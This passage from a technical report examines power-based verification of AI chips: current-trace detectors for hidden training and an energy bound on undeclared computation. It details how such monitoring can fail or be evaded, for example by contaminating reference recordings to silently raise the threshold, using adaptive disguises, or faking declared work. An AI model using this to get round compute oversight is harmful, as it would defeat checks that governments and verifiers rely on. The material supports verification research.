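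That is close to the seven an hour implied by the false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The true rate may be far lower, but 28 minutes of decode is too little data to establish it. For a verifier responsible for thousands of chips, even one false alarm per chip per day would mean thousands of investigations a day.

The scores also leave little margin for error. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while windows with co-located training, ordinary training or non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlap only because the first window of each decode run scored unusually high.

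The unthrottled run came closest to declared work. Its lowest score was 0.658, compared with the threshold of 0.629. But the threshold is based on one decode run and one idle run. Kimpson resampled these to estimate the uncertainty and found that the threshold could be as high as 0.641, which would leave a margin of 0.017. A modest change in the serving software or the chip's condition might eliminate that margin.

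### Two classifiers that failed in opposite ways

Kimpson also tested how well classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces would work on this chip. Kimpson refitted two classifiers by their recipe, an ordinary one using only the 930 ordinary traces and a hardened one that also used the 680 disguised traces. The table compares both with the detector fitted to declared work.

| Work on the chip | Flagged by the ordinary classifier | Flagged by the hardened classifier | Flagged by the declared-work detector |
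|---|---|---|---|
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Co-located training, 25% share | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Co-located training, 50% share (unthrottled) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Co-located training, 75% share | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary classifier missed the unthrottled run. The hardened classifier detected it but also labeled every window of declared prefill as training. The declared-work detector's figure for prefill is weaker evidence than it appears, because the detector was fitted partly on the same windows.

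The opposite failures most likely come from differences in the training examples. Each ordinary trace records a single kind of work, so a window that mixes training with decode resembles none of them, but the classifier still has to choose a label. The disguised traces add many examples of training surrounded by inference, all labeled as training. These make the classifier more likely to label a window as training even when it looks mostly like inference, which helps with the unthrottled run but hurts with prefill.

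Neither set of traces included decode or a model as small as the one on this chip. Kimpson's equipment also sampled more slowly and lacked a filter that the original had. On the original traces, the refitted classifier reached 91 percent accuracy instead of 97, so differences in measurement may explain some of the errors.

The hardened classifier's false-alarm rate across all declared decode and prefill windows was 16.7 percent, but this average understates the problem with prefill because the recordings contained five times as much decode as prefill. The rate could be several times higher for a service that handles long prompts.

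Classifiers did much better when Kimpson fitted them to recordings from the same chip. One classifier was given examples of ordinary training and the other disguises, but not of co-location. On the test day, it flagged every co-located window and 1.5 percent of decode windows. Checking against declared work may therefore do better largely because it uses recordings of the monitored chip, rather than because it leaves out examples of training. However, the classifier's threshold was fragile because almost all the declared windows used to set it scored exactly zero. A single vote for training among the 500 trees was enough to flag a window the classifier had identified as AI work.

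### Silent and loud failures

The detector depends entirely on its recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the recordings are incomplete or contain training, the detector can raise alarms during declared work (a loud failure), which alerts the verifier to a problem, or it can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong (a silent failure).

| Work used to fit the detector | Work used to set the threshold | Co-located windows flagged | Alarms during declared work | Failure |
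|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | 100% | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | Almost constant when idle | Loud |
| Decode | Decode and idle | 0% | None | Silent |

When Kimpson left idling out of both parts of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. That makes it useless, but the failure is easy to notice. Leaving idling out of the fit but keeping it in the threshold recordings was much worse, because the monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. The detector gave idle windows high scores because it had no examples of them. The rule for setting the threshold treated those scores as normal and raised the threshold to 0.786, which was above the scores for hidden training.

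Training that runs while the verifier makes the recordings can also make the detector fail silently. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training to the 340 windows that determine the threshold, and the detector then missed the unthrottled run entirely. The threshold is set at the 95th percentile, so anything that makes up just over 5 percent of these recordings can control it.

Including training windows in the fitting data has a similar effect, because the detector comes to treat training as normal. With 50 windows of training added to the 680 of declared work, the detector no longer flagged a separate run of full fine-tuning, but it still flagged all of a LoRA run. The typical detection rate for the unthrottled run did not fall to zero until training made up about 60 percent of the fitting data.

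These results also limit where a verifier can use the method. If the operator is allowed to fine-tune models on a chip, the recordings of its declared work must include that training, and the detector may then accept other training as well. The method is best suited to chips with no declared training.

### Safeguards for the verifier

The verifier has to witness the recordings and make sure no training runs during them. This is hard because the operator controls the software. Scher and Thiergart don't know how much access inspectors would need to be confident that the declared code is the code running. They suggest that inspectors with access to sensitive code might have to live on site, with limited communication with home.

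The recordings should also cover several sessions. Decode was stable across five runs on four days, with only five of 850 windows flagged, each at the start of a run. But data from two of those days were used in the fit, and data from another helped set the threshold. When Kimpson built a reference from a few minutes of decode on one day, it flagged 29 percent of the decode from other days. Idling also varied between days. The complete detector flagged 9 percent of idle windows on the day whose data determined the threshold and 0.1 percent the day before.

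The reference has to include every declared workload. When prefill was left out, the detector flagged all of it. One detector could cover decode, prefill and idling, so a verifier doesn't need a separate one for each. The verifier should still test the detector on further recordings of each declared workload, because the silent failure in the table began with a workload missing from the fit.

Finally, the verifier should regularly run known training to check that the monitor still responds. This test immediately exposes the silent monitor in the table, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training, but it doesn't expose every fault. After the 18 training windows had raised the threshold, the detector missed the unthrottled run but still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training. Training that runs alone on the chip is too different from serving to reveal a small shift in the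 threshold. A better test would run a small amount of training beside the declared service, so that its scores are close to those of the declared work.

The method therefore does need examples of training, but only to test the monitor. That is still an advantage over a classifier, whose accuracy depends on how well its examples represent the training an operator might try to hide.

### What an alarm means

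An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored in the same range. The detector also flagged a run that did all the computation of training but discarded every update, so an alarm can't prove that a model's weights changed.

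Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry without establishing a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors then review the code to find out whether a violation occurred or the detector needs new recordings. A new model or a new version of the serving engine may change the current, so routine changes could cause many reviews.

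A classifier could help inspectors decide which alarms to investigate first. The one Kimpson fitted to this chip raised no alarm during the non-AI work. Neither method estimates how much undeclared computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* addresses that separate problem.

### From one small model to a commercial service

The model in these tests is tiny by commercial standards. In 16-bit precision, its weights would take about 0.34 GB, which an H200 can read in roughly 0.07 milliseconds. An eight-billion-parameter model needs at least 3.3 milliseconds for each decode step. Its decode timing would therefore be quite different, and the difference between decode and training might change too.

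Kimpson recorded decode, prefill and idling in separate runs, but a commercial service mixes all three within seconds as traffic changes. A reference that covers every normal mixture would have to be broader, and with a margin of only 0.017, it could easily include some of the scores that now indicate hidden training. The test day had no prefill, so the false-alarm rate on new recordings is unknown even for pure prefill.

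Kimpson also tested only one way of sharing a chip, time-slicing, and not MPS, MIG or a co-serving engine like DeltaServe. Detection could be considerably worse with these other methods, because there may be no switching between programs to make the current unusual.

The near-perfect detection rates apply only to fixed disguises, because none of the hidden training adapted to the detector. An operator with its own H200 and probe could compare its disguises with recordings of declared work in advance and keep adjusting them. The runs also didn't include diluted LoRA, the disguise that caused the most trouble in earlier studies.

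The probe measures current in the auxiliary power cable and misses the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot. The equipment also had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to sample correctly. Those frequencies can appear as false low-frequency signals, which barely affected the training recordings but may have dominated the idle ones. Because the idle recordings helped set the threshold, better equipment could change the threshold.

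A verifier may not be allowed to put a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that agreements will rarely allow this, and that meters will more often measure a whole rack or building about ten times a second. The update on a single chip is invisible at that level. A large training run can still stand out because thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second.

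In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of such readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. But training replaced inference as the main workload in their simulated data center. They didn't simulate training on the spare capacity of chips that are still serving, where the serving load would keep interrupting the common rhythm.

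## How much undeclared work a power reading cannot exclude

Proposed agreements limit the number of operations, but a detector that recognizes unusual work doesn't measure how much of it ran. Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to estimate the number from the chip's total energy use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how much hidden work a chip could do while its total energy use still looked consistent with the declared work. In their worst case for an A100, the hidden work exceeds what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

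Energy use is a good measure of computation when nobody is trying to hide any. In *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a University of Chicago research fellow estimated the number of operations in 21 training workloads from a small board's power draw and memory activity. After calibration on similar workloads, the average error was 4.5 percent. All the workloads used 32-bit numbers, and the fellow didn't test attempts to mislead the estimator.

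### Why energy per operation varies

Kimpson, Baker and Graham start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = rF + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P₀ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The verifier could calculate F from the power reading if r and P₀ were fixed, but r depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the location of the data and the supply voltage.

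The number format matters most, because arithmetic on longer numbers uses more circuitry. On an A100, 32-bit floating-point operations used about 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit integer operations under otherwise equal conditions.

The values matter because circuits use energy when their bits switch between 0 and 1, and multiplying varied data causes much more switching than multiplying zeros. In the A100 tests, the values that used the most energy used 1.88 times as much as those that used the least. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, by Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, also reports that changing only the values in a matrix multiplication changed power by up to 38 percent, with almost no change in running time. In an earlier A100 test, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), random values drew 67 percent more power than fixed ones.

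This effect can disappear from the power reading when a chip is at its power limit. Ujeniya (2025), in *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU*, found that random values raised an A100's power at an unchanged clock speed. On an H100 capped at 500 watts, random values slowed the calculation instead.

The location of the data made only a 4 percent difference in the A100 tests, because the chip used each number it fetched in many operations. Decode reuses its data much less. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per tensor-core operation and 11.68 per bit read from memory, so reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 picojoules. Each customer's token uses that weight in two operations, so the read adds about 93 picojoules per operation with one customer in the batch and about 3 with 32. A verifier who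 doesn't know the batch size would be far more uncertain about decode than the A100 tests suggest.

Energy per operation also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which the chip adjusts along with its clock speed. The researchers couldn't control the clock on their cluster, so they assumed that voltage can change the energy by a factor of about 1.5. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) projects from simulations that lowering a GPU's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5 percent. The same work would then take about 12 percent less energy.

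The same energy total can therefore correspond to very different amounts of work. In the A100 tests, 100 joules powered about 5 trillion operations in the least efficient case and 127 trillion in the most efficient.

### How the bound works

Suppose the verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but not how much energy each one used. The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain at its highest plausible cost, with the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work and overhead actually use less, the difference is available for hidden work. Dividing that difference by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the most hidden work that the energy total allows:

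C_hidden ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_declared + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

C_hidden and C_declared are the numbers of hidden and declared operations, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in overhead energy.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. The final bound is whichever limit is smaller:

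β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

- β(h) is the largest amount of hidden work that the reading can't exclude. The unit is the number of operations the chip could do in the same period at its rated speed in the declared format.
- h is the share of that capacity that the declared work uses.
- s is (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden, the number of hidden operations that the uncertainty about one declared operation could pay for.
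- b is the hidden work that the uncertainty about overhead could pay for, in the same unit as β.
- γ is the chip's rated speed in the hidden format divided by its rated speed in the declared format.

β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit floating point (fp16) and 624 trillion in int8, so γ is 2 for int8 work hidden beside fp16 work.

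### Measuring the terms on an A100

The researchers assumed the verifier can confirm the declared work's format, and they measured the other terms in three experiments. In the first, they ran matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data location and values. In fp16, energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

In the second experiment, overhead power in several idle states ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5 percent error in the readings brought the uncertainty to 41.2 watts.

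The third experiment measured the extra energy that hidden work uses. The researchers ran the same fp16 work in a series of 10-second windows and added different amounts of other work in the time left over. Each added operation used at least 0.51 picojoules in int8 or 0.76 in fp16. Dividing the window's total energy by its operations would have overstated the energy per added operation, because the chip uses some power even when idle.

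For hidden int8 work, these measurements give

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion operations a second) ≈ 0.26

The bound on hidden work is highest when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. At that point, hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. If hidden work also has to use fp16, each operation uses more energy and γ falls to 1, which lowers the worst case to 0.66. A constructed test showed that a total the verifier would accept can hide work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity.

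Newer chips could raise the bound because they support faster formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports about 1,930 trillion operations a second in fp16 and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit format, so γ could be about 4. That alone would raise the worst case to 1.56, using the A100's values for s and b. The energy per operation would also change. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), a consumer chip drew about 17 watts in a 4-bit test and about 46 in 8-bit tests.

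### Serving at 20, 42 and 70 percent of capacity

The table applies the formula to three levels of declared fp16 serving, with hidden work in int8.

| Capacity used by declared serving | Hidden work the energy allows | Hidden work the free time allows | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When declared serving uses 20 percent of the chip's capacity, the chip has plenty of time for hidden work, but there is little declared work to explain the extra energy. Declared serving performs about 62 trillion operations a second, and the uncertainty about their power draw is 68 watts. Overhead adds 41 watts. Together, these 109 watts could power about 214 trillion hidden operations a second, or 69 percent of capacity.

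When declared work takes 70 percent of the chip's time, the same uncertainties come to about 279 watts, enough to power work equal to 1.76 times the chip's capacity. But only 30 percent of the chip's time is left for undeclared work, which limits that work to 0.60 of the chip's fp16 capacity, even in the faster int8 format.

These percentages measure arithmetic, so a chip can look busy at a low percentage. In the earlier example of an H100 decoding for 32 customers, serving used nearly all the memory bandwidth but only about 10 percent of peak arithmetic. At that level, the formula gives a bound of 0.47 with the A100's values. Many decode-heavy services would be in this low range, where energy sets the limit. Their actual bound could be higher, because the researchers measured s on matrix multiplications rather than on decode.

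### Information that narrows the bound

The next table shows how much a verifier gains from further information or assumptions. Each row gives the worst case over all levels of declared work.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Energy total and the declared format | 1.16 |
| Hidden work also uses fp16 | 0.66 |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
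| Re-running, and hidden work uses fp16 | 0.23 |
| Re-running, and hidden work costs as much as the transformer blocks tested | 0.071 |
| The same, and the card was in use throughout | 0.059 |
| The same, with overhead measured directly | 0.030 |

Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chip replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a measurement. Some uncertainty remains because two chips don't use exactly the same energy. The result of 0.34 assumes they differ by 0.05 picojoules per operation.

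That assumption is plausible for chips of the same model, but not certain. The researchers' measurements agreed to within 2 to 3 percent on four A100s. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 watts, apparently because they had moved to another A100. Larger fleets may vary more. *PRISM* (2025) reports differences of 1.64 to 14.04 percent in the time production GPUs took to multiply matrices, based on more than 20,000 chips. Although those figures don't measure energy, they are a reason to test more than four cards. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, the worst case would be 0.54.

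The verifier also has to know the chip's clock speed, because clock speed and voltage change together. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the worst case at about 1. Signed clock readings, locked clocks or an antenna that picks up the chip's emissions could provide it, but the researchers consider none of these ready for use.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on the kind of hidden work. The 0.51-picojoule minimum comes from multiplying zeros, which can't train a model, so a higher minimum makes sense. The researchers therefore ran an int8 version of a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a language model, on real text. Of the two configurations tested, the one that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. But the test ran a trained layer without training it, so it doesn't establish a minimum for backward passes or optimizer updates.

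The final steps concern overhead. A card that works throughout the window can't be as cold as an unused one, so the uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the worst case falls to 0.059. A trusted measurement of overhead would reduce the uncertainty to about 8.5 watts and the worst case to 0.030.

Even 0.059 could add up across a fleet. It is about 18 trillion operations a second on one A100, so 10,000 cards at that level would reach 10²⁴ operations in about nine weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers haven't extended the bound to many chips with shared power and cooling. An operator could also spread declared work across the chips in whatever way left the most uncertainty.

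### Testing the assumptions

The bound assumes a meter that the operator can't falsify and that measures all the power. The experiments used the A100's own energy counter, which an owner could falsify. A meter on the power feed would avoid that problem, but it would also measure cooling and power conversion losses, which would increase the uncertainty about overhead. The current probe from the detection experiments wouldn't work, because it can't measure average power.

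A battery or other energy store between the meter and the chips could also smooth the power trace. Kimpson and colleagues discuss this as a way to hide the rhythm of training, and suggest measuring power between the store and the chips. Smoothing does less to hide the total energy used, because everything except what was already in the store must eventually pass through the meter, along with the energy lost in charging and discharging.

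The bound also assumes that the operator performed the declared work. If the operator invented some of the requests, the energy reserved for them could go to hidden work instead. Each skipped fp16 operation would free about 0.76 picojoules, enough for one and a half hidden int8 operations at the lowest energy per operation. At 20 percent declared utilization, inventing half the declared work would raise the bound from 0.69 to about 0.84.

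The verifier can check serving by recomputing a sample of answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inference usually gives bit-identical results on different cards of the same model, provided the verifier uses the same software, number format and batch size. Rounding errors change with the batch size, so they can also reveal an incorrectly declared batch size, though some batch sizes give identical results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) is more tolerant and compares the output tokens with those of a trusted reference that uses the same random seed. Both methods test whether the declared computation produced the answers, but neither rules out a separate training job on the same chip.

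The A100 experiments ran declared and hidden work one after the other, but under MPS the two can run at the same time. If serving and training then draw less power together than the sum of what each adds alone, as the programs in IBM's tests did, a hidden operation could use less than 0.51 picojoules, and the bound would be too low. The clock speed also stayed within about 3 percent during the main measurements, but the researchers assume that an operator can change it, which could increase the uncertainty further.

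Other choices make the bound too high. It assumes that declared and hidden work both use the least energy possible while overhead is also at its lowest, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also uses rated speeds. With the speeds the researchers measured, γ falls to 1.25 and the worst case to 0.91. The figure of 1.16 is therefore best understood as an estimate for one type of chip under the stated assumptions.

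### Why pattern-based detectors do better

A detector can recognize hidden training even when the energy total is consistent with a large amount of it, because the detector uses how power varies over time, which the total leaves out. A chip that draws a steady 400 watts for 10 seconds uses 4,000 joules. A chip that alternates between 650 and 150 watts for equal times over the same period uses the same energy, but its power trace is clearly different.

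The current-based detectors of Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp rely on such differences in shape, but the bound uses only the total, which doesn't show them.

The detectors' high scores come from tests on a fixed set of disguises, while the bound allows for any combination of energy requirements within the measured ranges. An operator who found a disguise that the detectors missed would still have to stay within the energy total.

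In principle, the shape of the trace could also narrow the estimate of how much work ran, because real chips can't change their power arbitrarily fast or exceed their maximum speed at any moment. The researchers expect that a verifier who modeled such limits could learn more than from the total alone, but they leave this to future work.

A reliable detector could also limit hidden work by limiting the time available for it. If work could go undetected for at most ten minutes a day, an A100 running int8 at its rated speed could do about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time. That is 1.4 percent of its daily fp16 capacity, a tighter limit than the energy total gives even under the strongest assumptions. But this would require a detector that works on real services and against operators who adapt to it, and existing tests cover neither.
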